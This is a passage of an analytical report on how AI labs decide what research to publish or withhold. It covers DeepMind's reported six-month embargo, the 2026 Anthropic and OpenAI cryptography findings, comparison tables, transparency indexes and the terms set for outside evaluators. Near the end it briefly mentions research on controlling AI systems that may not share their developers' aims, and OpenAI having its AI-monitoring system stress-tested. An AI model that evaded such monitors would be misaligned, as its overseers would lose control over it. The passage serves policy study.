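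Missing negative results are the most serious part of the complaint, because they can mislead people about the papers that do appear. If a lab compares its model with a rival's on 20 tasks, wins on 10, and publishes all 10 wins but only 2 of the losses, readers see a win rate of 83% instead of the true 50%, even though every published result is accurate. An embargo that blocked no papers outright would still do some of this damage. Six months after a comparison, both companies may have replaced the models in it, and Google can answer that the problem was in an old version.

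DeepMind could cite safety as a reason to withhold a cheaper training method, but not a comparison that makes Gemini look bad, because customers and governments need to know where a model fails. Outsiders can often run such comparisons on public models themselves, as DeepMind could point out, but they can't see the versions Google hasn't released or the tests its staff ran with full access.

### Papers and speech in 2026

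In September 2026 Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes research on how AGI will affect society. Shane Legg is its managing editor, and its first papers covered economic policy, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing (Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its founders promised to include people who disagree with each other. The institute adds to what the company shares, but its research would hardly help anyone build a competitor to Gemini, so the lab gives up little by publishing it. One of the first papers, on economic policy, already appears on DeepMind's list of publications.

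A month earlier, Google had moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by the whistleblower advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech, reports fears that the team will lose access and independence. If the team's members help judge whether research is hazardous, they now do so from a department that also handles Google's relations with governments.

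In November the Washington Post reported on a dispute over what DeepMind's staff may say in public. Many London staff had signed contracts that forbid them to disparage the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google responded that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed new employees' contracts. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

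The clause covers criticism of the company and does not directly affect when a paper may appear. But the public knows about the six-month embargo only because seven scientists described it to a reporter, and one DeepMind employee told the Post that the clause's purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

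## The cryptography findings withheld by Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were keeping their methods secret. They set no end date, whereas DeepMind's reported embargo, which protects its competitive position, ends after six months. Anthropic and OpenAI also had little to gain commercially from hiding flaws in cryptography that their own systems use.

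### How the mathematics can be weak

Websites, phones and banks use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to check who is at the other end of a connection. Each user has a private key and a public key. The public key is easy to calculate from the private key, but the reverse is, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow. In RSA, one widely used system, the easy direction is multiplying two large prime numbers and the slow one is recovering them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system, relies on a different calculation with points on a curve. Anyone who could reverse these calculations could work out other people's private keys, then read their messages or forge their signatures.

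These cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that certain calculations are slow to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but people trust the systems because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) called such assumptions shaky in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* and warned that AI might overturn them.

A cryptographic system has a mathematical weakness if it can be broken faster than people thought possible, though the attack may still be far too slow to use. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. If a later improvement cut the attack to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same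 machine would finish in two weeks.

Most security flaws are programming mistakes that the software's maker can correct. Weak cryptography is insecure even when a program implements it perfectly, because its designers relied on a mathematical problem that is easier to solve than they believed. Longer keys may help for a while, but the lasting remedy is to rely on a different problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems and is designed to resist future quantum computers. Both ends of a connection have to switch, and switching does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and hopes to decrypt later.

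### What the labs disclosed and withheld

In their joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the labs said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say how much faster an attack becomes, whether it needs a quantum computer, or whether both labs found the same weaknesses.

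The labs said they do this research because finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They did not explicitly say why they kept details secret, but the reason is clearly misuse, since they also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Misuse explains why they withheld the methods better than why they withheld the dates, since dates would not help anyone break a code. Exact dates could show competitors how capable each lab's unreleased models were at the time, and show the public how long the government had known before it gave a warning. Anthropic was less guarded about a mathematical result in October, when it gave the day its model had found the core of the algorithm.

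The labs said they had restricted access to the findings but did not say who still had access. The US government knows about the findings, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, briefed its British counterparts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been "briefed on something". In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know about the findings have sworn to keep them secret.

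Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". That wording doesn't make clear who made the final decision. Altman was clearer on a podcast the next day, saying that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". By his account, the government can decide what these labs disclose, whereas the outside experts DeepMind consulted on AlphaFold only gave advice.

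The labs also moved up their plans to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Although outsiders cannot check the findings, they can see that both companies are making an expensive change much earlier than planned.

### The government's two descriptions of the threat

The public first heard about the discoveries from the US government. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and described "a significant threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

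The descriptions are compatible if they concern different readers. A military network may carry secrets that matter for thirty years, so an attack that becomes practical in ten years is a serious problem, especially if an enemy is already recording the traffic. Most shops have less to fear from such an attack. The second notice's wording is also narrower than it looks, because a threat could be immediate for a few targets without being widespread.

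The NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for these networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had broken these methods. The agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call to switch. The next day NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks NIST meant research on lattices that Anthropic had already published. If so, NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, has told organisations to hurry without publicly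 assessing the secret findings.

The clearest confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but added that it posed no immediate threat (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The centre learned of the discovery from the NSA and so may not have checked the mathematics independently, but a second government has now publicly vouched for the result.

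### The mathematics they published

In the same autumn both labs published other results that bear on cryptography.

| Result | What it concerns | What the lab released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | How hard certain logic problems are | The proof, including a version that a computer had checked |
| Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, October | The same question | The algorithm |
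| Anthropic's lattice papers, 30 November | The mathematics behind NIST's new standards | The papers, after outside review |
| The findings both labs announced on 5 December | Unnamed cryptography in use | That they exist, and some of what they do not affect |

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Solving it means determining whether any set of answers satisfies them all. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), contains an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

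Anthropic's lattice papers are closer to practical codebreaking. The lattices here are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography hides a secret by picking a point slightly off the grid, and an attacker has to find the nearest grid point. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which consist of *k* blocks of size *n* with a repeating pattern. The pattern makes the systems efficient but gives attackers something to exploit.

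Anthropic found a quantum attack that exploits it. For a fixed *k*, the attack takes roughly *n* to the power *c* log *n* steps, where *c* depends on *k*. With *n* = 256, the value in NIST's standards, and logarithms to base 2, this is 2 to the power 64*c*. Doubling *n* to 512 would raise the exponent only to 81*c*, about a quarter more. Cryptographers had expected the exponent to roughly double, so larger blocks add much less security than they had thought.

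The attack is nevertheless useless against the standards today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. NIST also makes its stronger versions by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the slower growth doesn't directly apply to them. CIRG recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort.

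Anthropic gave these cryptographers the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also showed them to the US government. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic published the papers so that others could scrutinise them. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

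Anthropic had apparently done something similar before. Greg, a forum user, wrote in *AI, Crypto, and Quantum Computers* (2026) that some months earlier the company had found weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and linked to an Anthropic research page about them.

### Where the labs seem to draw the line

Neither lab has said how it decided which results to publish, so the criteria can only be inferred. Anthropic's 2023 rule against publishing capabilities research doesn't explain the choice, since none of these results shows how to build a better AI system. The labs most likely considered how close each attack comes to working on systems that people use. The lattice attack is very far from working on them, and the withheld attacks are presumably much closer.

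Immediate danger doesn't distinguish the published findings from the secret ones, however, because the labs say the secret findings pose no immediate threat either. The labs must also have considered how quickly others could improve an attack. CIRG expects someone to improve the lattice attack in the near future, though it doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic accepted that risk when it published the attack.

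Defenders may also have had more to gain from the lattice findings. Organisations are still adopting lattice cryptography, so a warning about structured lattices can influence which systems they choose and how large they make the keys. The lattice papers also contain results that strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, a less efficient alternative. Organisations are advised to replace older cryptography whatever the details of the attack, so publishing those details would help most defenders less than publishing the lattice findings, and would help attackers more.

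Sorting results by subject would not have worked well, because a general result about computing can be used in codebreaking within weeks of a lab publishing it. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result that looks like pure theory. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential, so they do not seem to endanger anyone.

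### How the warnings gave away part of the secret

The government and the labs needed to give people a reason to replace their cryptography, but everything they said about the problem narrowed down where it might be.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, concluded from the NSA's notices that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought, while RSA and a larger curve might be adequate for now (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the notices mentioned no such progress.

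The labs gave more clues about which systems were affected in a statement two days later. They said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, which ruled out a software bug, and they explicitly ruled out the lattice standards. They also recommended post-quantum cryptography as the remedy, which suggested a public-key system, because NIST's post-quantum standards replace those but not other kinds of encryption, such as the ciphers that encrypt hard disks. Only a few public-key systems are in wide use, so an attentive reader could narrow the possibilities to a short list.

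Others narrowed the list of possible algorithms further. According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048 (Bloomingbit, December 2026, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*). The labs have confirmed none of this. If Valsorda is right, though, it stayed secret for about a day after the first notices which algorithms were affected.

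The warnings also gave researchers a reason to keep searching when they might otherwise have given up after a month, because they now knew that a faster method existed and roughly where to look.

The labs still had to say what the findings did not affect. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) had connected the NSA's notice to Anthropic's lattice papers. A reader who made the same connection might have put off adopting the lattice standards and kept using the cryptography that was actually at risk. The labs removed this reason for delay by saying that the findings were unrelated to the papers.

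The vagueness of the rest also caused problems. Prince advised people to assume the worst about both RSA and elliptic curves, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the notices. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian worries that the switch will be like the year-2000 computer upgrades but without the years of planning, and that hasty changes will knock out important systems.

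If the labs named the algorithms, organisations could replace the weakest cryptography first, but attackers would also know where to start. Attackers can already act on Valsorda's guess because they lose little if he is wrong, but a hospital with a limited budget has more to lose by basing its plans on it.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Two unnamed sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, get a "first look" at significant findings, and limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding rules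 or who would enforce them.

The labs did not mention a pause in their statement. They wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities. This could be accurate, since testing may be separate from the work they paused, but readers could not tell from it that research had stopped.

They did hint at disagreement with the NSA by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning MIT cryptographer who co-founded the company Duality Technologies. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people strengthen cryptography by attacking it. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she sees the recent findings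 as a reason to build defences that organisations can adapt, not as proof that current encryption is failing.

A lab can keep looking for attacks and still disclose them carefully, by telling people who can prepare a defence and withholding the method from everyone else. Stopping the research would prevent new methods from leaking, but defenders would lose the chance to hear about the next weakness before an adversary finds it. The NSA has not publicly explained why it prefers a pause. It might reasonably worry that spies could steal each new attack, particularly while most systems still use the old cryptography.

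Goldwasser's premise also implies that the labs can achieve only so much by secrecy, as was true of GPT-2 because others could replicate it. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third may well do the same. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". As with GPT-2, secrecy can still hinder less capable attackers, at least until someone else publishes the method.

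In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), industry figures and independent experts similarly argued that the proposed research controls would harm national security. The AI companies have a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, but Soghoian and the academic cryptographers do not obviously share it.

### A secret held by a few labs and officials

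Soghoian's main complaint is that the people who understand the problem can't explain it. Cryptographers who speak publicly risk losing access to information about perhaps the most important event of their careers. Everyone else has to piece together hints from a few people who may not know anything. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for the government instead of the NSA.

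The NSA's job gives him reason to distrust it. The agency protects American networks, but it also reads other people's communications, and a secret weakness in widely used cryptography would help it do so. He asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses before the labs reported them. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery is new suggests that it didn't, but Whitehouse may have meant only that it was new to his own agency. The NSA's public warning counts somewhat in its favour, since an agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would not have urged everyone to abandon the old cryptography.

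The labs are restricting their commercial models so that customers can't use them to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which further concentrates knowledge. These safeguards hinder criminals, but they also make it harder for honest cryptographers to rediscover the weakness and publish it, or to check whether the government has described it fairly. The labs did not say whether outside researchers could apply for an exemption.

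The lattice papers suggest a less restrictive arrangement. Anthropic let several outside cryptographers examine its results before publication, and the cryptographers published an assessment under their own names. A similar group could examine the secret findings under a confidentiality agreement, then tell the public how serious the danger is and which systems to replace first. Like the officials now, its members couldn't disclose everything they knew, but they wouldn't work for an AI lab or a spy agency.

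### No patch and no deadline

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "responsible disclosure", and the NSA used nearly the same words for what the AI companies did in 2026. The description fits the 2026 case better, because the labs had found a real flaw and reported it to someone.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Many researchers also set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires even if the maker has done nothing. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. DeepMind's researchers gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT in 2023.

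No single maker can receive a report of weak cryptography and send out a fix. Many products use the same mathematics, and their owners will switch at very different speeds. A 90-day deadline counted from the joint statement would expire on 5 March 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI may still be switching their own systems. Google has set itself a target of 2029, according to Otto. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, although Otto gives the overall federal deadline as 2030. Some equipment can't take the new cryptography and will need replacing.

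The labs may wait forever if they withhold the findings until everyone is safe. But if they publish once most large services have switched, slower organisations such as hospitals and small governments will bear most of the risk. Ordinary vulnerability disclosure has a milder version of this problem because some people never install updates, but researchers accept it since most users can update within days or weeks.

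Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they will stop withholding the findings. Mid-2027 is a target for their own systems, and they did not promise to publish anything when they reach it. They could have tied disclosure to an outside event, such as NIST withdrawing the affected standards or another group publishing the same attack. They could also release the names of the algorithms first and the methods years later. Even setting a date to review the decision would let outsiders know when to ask again, without helping an attacker.

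If the NSA's proposed rules take effect, the labs may not be free to set such a date. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-US cryptographers could lose the right to see their own work if it is classified.

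## How the criteria compare, and whether the labs' records match them

With the cryptography findings there are seven cases, and the same five questions apply to each.

| Case | What the lab withheld | Reason | Who decided | Evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Nothing specific; a forecast of less publishing | Safety and security | Not stated | None given | Nothing stated |
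| GPT-2, 2019 | At first, the larger models' weights, the dataset and the training code | Misuse | OpenAI | Misuse tests, reader surveys, monitoring of forums | At first only a promise to discuss it again in six months |
| DeepMind's biology models, 2020–2024 | AlphaMissense's weights; AlphaFold 3's code and weights for six months | Misuse for AlphaMissense, commercial for AlphaFold 3 | A committee endorsed AlphaFold 2's release; unclear for the others | Advice from outside specialists | Nothing stated; a protest changed the AlphaFold 3 decision |
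| Anthropic's rule, 2023 | Most capabilities research | Acceleration | Staff, with a formal review for hard cases | An argument, without measurements | Nothing stated for papers |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, computing, data, training method | Competition and safety | Not stated | None given | Nothing stated |
| DeepMind's reported embargo, 2025 | "Strategic" papers on generative AI | Commercial | Several unnamed approvers | None reported | Six months pass |
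| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Methods, names of algorithms, dates | Misuse | The labs and the US government | The findings, which a British agency called valid | Nothing stated |

### Which reasons go with which secrets

The labs' reasons depend heavily on what they are withholding. They cite misuse for things a stranger could use directly, such as GPT-2's weights, AlphaMissense's weights or an attack on cryptography. When they withhold details of how they build their best models, the main reason is usually competition, according to either the lab itself or its scientists speaking to a newspaper. Honest labs would follow roughly this pattern, since few criminals could afford to train a model.

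Anthropic is the exception, because its 2023 rule gives acceleration as the only reason for withholding research. It has since mentioned commercial reasons too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Training information overlaps with the research that the 2023 rule covers.

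On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave both reasons for withholding the same material. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a committee of British MPs, that the company had removed information from an outside evaluator's report because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White didn't say whether either reason would have been enough alone, a question OpenAI had also left open with GPT-4. Anthropic no longer explains its withholding by acceleration alone, though the letter doesn't show that it had a commercial motive in 2023.

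The labs have involved outsiders mainly when the concern was misuse. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four universities, DeepMind consulted dozens of specialists about AlphaFold, and Anthropic and OpenAI took their cryptography findings to the government. OpenAI also promised to consult outsiders about GPT-4, but it is unclear whether it did. No outsider is known to have advised on Anthropic's rule or DeepMind's embargo. One reason may be that labs can find independent experts on misuse, such as virologists, but the people who best know whether a training method would speed up a competitor work for that competitor.

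Only the embargo, which has the most openly commercial purpose of these cases, has a fixed end date. A lab can estimate how long a commercial lead will last much more easily than it can predict when a dangerous finding will become safe.

### Three test papers

The seven cases involve different technologies in different years, so they don't show whether the labs would disagree about the same paper. Three imaginary papers make the comparison easier. The first describes a way to train a model to a given level of performance with half the computation. The second describes a way to train models to admit when they don't know something, which makes them safer and easier to sell. The third presents a model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its function, which would be useful in medicine, farming and industry.

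| Stated criterion | Half-cost training | Admitting ignorance | Protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Silent, unless faster progress counts as a safety concern | Favours sharing | Could justify withholding, but sets no level of danger |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 factors | Mainly ease of replication applies | Replication and demand for good uses apply | Most factors apply, but OpenAI did not rank them |
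| OpenAI's GPT-4 reasons | Favour withholding | Competition conflicts with scientific value | Competition and safety conflict with scientific value |
| DeepMind's considerations for AlphaFold | Favour sharing | Favour sharing | Share unless harm becomes "meaningfully" easier |
| DeepMind's reported embargo | Six months, if "strategic" | Six months, if "strategic" | Applies only if the model counts as generative AI |
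| Anthropic's 2023 rule | Withhold, "generally" | Outside the rule; case-by-case review | Outside the rule; case-by-case review |
| The 2026 cryptography statement | Silent | Silent | Silent |

**The half-cost training method.** Anthropic's rule comes closest to deciding this case, because the company lists more efficient models as an example of capabilities research. OpenAI included the training method among the details of GPT-4 it would not disclose, but that statement explained a single decision and doesn't bind the company now. DeepMind's scientists would probably have to wait six months to publish. All three labs would therefore probably withhold the method at first, but only DeepMind's delay would have a set end.

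The formula in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, gives a rough idea of how much publishing a method would speed up a rival. Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. If the method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, using it on the same budget has the same effect as doubling C, which multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2ᵇ. With b = −0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, 2ᵇ is about 0.966, so the removable part falls by about 3.4%. Without the method, the rival would have to double its compute to get this seemingly small reduction.

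If the rival's computing doubles every year anyway, publishing the method gives it a year's growth at once. But if the rival would have found the method itself four months later, publishing brings that gain forward by only four months. A lab that withholds research because publishing could accelerate AI progress needs to estimate both the size of the gain and how long someone else would take to find the method. None of the labs' statements includes these estimates.

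The labs' criteria conflict over whether to publish the method for getting a model to admit ignorance. OpenAI's Charter commitment to spreading safety research favours publishing it. But the method would also improve OpenAI's product, which counts against publishing by the reasoning OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4. OpenAI has never said which consideration takes priority.

Anthropic would class the method as alignment capabilities research, like Constitutional AI, which it published. Publication is therefore likely, though not certain, because the company reviews papers individually. DeepMind's decision would depend on whether it counts safety work that customers would pay for as "strategic" and therefore subject to its embargo. There is no mention of an exemption for such work in published accounts of the embargo.

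A lab could try to satisfy everyone by publishing the finding and the test results but withholding the training data and settings. This would protect most of its lead and let it truthfully say that it had shared safety research, but it would do much less for safety than publishing the method. A rival that can't reproduce the method will go on selling a model that makes things up, so the method has to be public.

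For the protein model, DeepMind's experience is the most useful guide. DeepMind would ask specialists whether the model made harm meaningfully easier, and weigh that against its value to science. It might then withhold the weights, as it did with AlphaMissense.

OpenAI's test for the gpt-oss weights is more definite. If the protein model stayed below the "High" danger threshold and added little to what open models could already do, OpenAI could release weights that DeepMind would have withheld. But OpenAI wrote that test for models, so it doesn't settle whether to publish a paper describing one.

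Anthropic's rule doesn't cover the protein model, because the model is good at one kind of task and the rule concerns methods that make AI better at any sort of task. Anthropic might still review the paper for dangerous information, but the criteria for that review are private. The 2026 cryptography statement contains no general criterion, though the labs' conduct in that case suggests they might warn people who could prepare a defence before telling anyone else.

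The three labs would probably agree most about how to study the protein model, because they can all draw on what biosecurity specialists know. They would probably agree least about what to do with the safety method, because there is no accepted way to weigh the benefit of making rivals safer against the risk of making them stronger.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, set an outside standard for these decisions by issuing six recommendations for responsible publication. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers and to make it normal to discuss harmful consequences. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identify bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer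 review and to create a separate process for judging papers by their risks.

DeepMind's review committee best matches the advice on early review, because it looked at projects as well as finished papers. OpenAI did well on disclosure with GPT-2, listing the misuses it feared and publishing its tests. It also described GPT-4's dangers at length while withholding how it had built the model. In their main statements on publishing, none of the three labs mentions rewarding people who identify harmful consequences. Google Research came close to doing the opposite in 2020, when its lawyers toned down a paper on language models.

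*Nature* could have acted as an outside check on AlphaFold 3, but its editors made an exception to their policy on code.

The recommendations are mostly about how to think through harm. A lab could follow all of them and still embargo a harmless paper for six months to protect its lead. They also don't specify how much danger would justify withholding something, so a lab couldn't use them to decide whether to withhold any of the three test papers. They are useful here mainly as examples of what a lab can do without revealing anything hazardous: review early, disclose the consequences it considered, and let someone else look.

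### What the labs publish

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, collected the papers on safe AI development that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It counted papers on ways to make AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and sorted them into nine approaches. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), IAPS reported that none of the papers was specifically about controlling AI systems that may not share their developer's aims, or about the safety of many AI systems interacting.

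The total is 61 papers on IAPS's own page but 80 in the version that Stein-Perlman posted on the forum LessWrong, which covers the same labs and months. IAPS presumably revised what it included. Because the totals differ this much, it is unwise to rank the labs by a gap of a few papers.

The absence of papers on control is more interesting, but it has at least two explanations. The labs may have done hardly any such work by mid-2024, or they may have done some and kept it private. OpenAI certainly works on control now. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it recently had METR stress-test the system it uses to monitor its own AI.

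*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers a longer period and more organisations. It examines 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 at six American universities and five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft), and classes 1,178 of them, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability. That percentage can't be used to score any one company, because it combines companies with universities and because "reliability" includes much ordinary work on making products function.

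A smaller analysis, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, covers only the three labs. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's list of publications. It uses a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounds the safety probability to yes or no.

Rounding causes trouble for the same papers that the labs' criteria do, those on methods that make models both safer and more useful. Suppose a lab publishes 20 such papers and the language model gives each a 45% chance of being safety research. Rounding each one down gives a count of zero safety papers, although adding up the probabilities would give nine. At 55%, all 20 would be counted. The sources also differ. Blog posts cover only what a company has chosen to advertise, and DeepMind's list of papers goes back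 only to 2023.

Even with better classification, the main problem would remain: nobody outside a lab can count its unpublished work. Suppose one lab completes 40 safety papers and 10 capabilities papers and publishes them all, while another completes 100 of each and publishes 40 on safety and 10 on capabilities. In both public records, 80% of the papers are about safety, but the second lab has withheld 150 papers, including 60 on safety that other developers might have used.

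Many papers on cheaper training would therefore be evidence that Anthropic was not following its rule, but many safety papers would not confirm that it was. A company would produce the same record if it did little capabilities research, or if it published only the safety papers that brought it good publicity.

DeepMind's embargo is even harder to test, because a delayed paper looks much like any other once it appears. A paper published in June that compares Gemini only with models from the previous autumn may have been finished long before, but peer review causes similar delays. A fair test would need the date on which the researchers asked for permission to publish, which only the lab has.

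### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team led from Stanford University, scores companies on how much they disclose about a flagship AI model and how they build and distribute it, rather than on their papers. For the third edition, in December 2025, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including all three labs (with Google scored as a whole), according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team gathered information on each company's practices, scored it against a list of indicators, and gave the company a chance to clarify.

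The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. Part of the decline may come from changes the team made to the indicators and to how it gathered information for this edition. Comparing companies within a year is therefore safer than comparing scores between years.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, among the six companies included in every edition, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Google and OpenAI scored zero in the category for basic information about the model, which includes the kinds of input it accepts.

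Anthropic did this well without submitting its own report. Google and OpenAI each sent the Stanford team a transparency report, on Gemini 2.5 and o3 respectively, but the team compiled the Claude 4 report itself, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. A company that files its own report can point to disclosures the team would have missed, so the comparison probably isn't biased in Anthropic's favor.

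OpenAI's fall fits the forecast in its Charter that it would publish less, but competition, the reason OpenAI listed first for withholding details of GPT-4, explains the fall better than safety does. The index barely tests Anthropic's rule, because a company could score well by describing its data, its policies and the effects of its product without revealing any new training methods.

### What outside evaluators may publish

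In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders see some of their unpublished work and report on it. The conditions the labs set for those reports are also publication criteria, applied to other people's writing.

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessments. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one was that the company should have time to fix problems before a report appears.

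In private, both companies asked for more control over what outside evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said the labs feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. The labs still wanted strict control over publication as of 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

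Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

Another person told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If AI is speeding up a lab's research, the public has reason to know how much and how, because the lab may be losing the ability to check its own work. But rivals would want the same information so they could copy the lab's methods.

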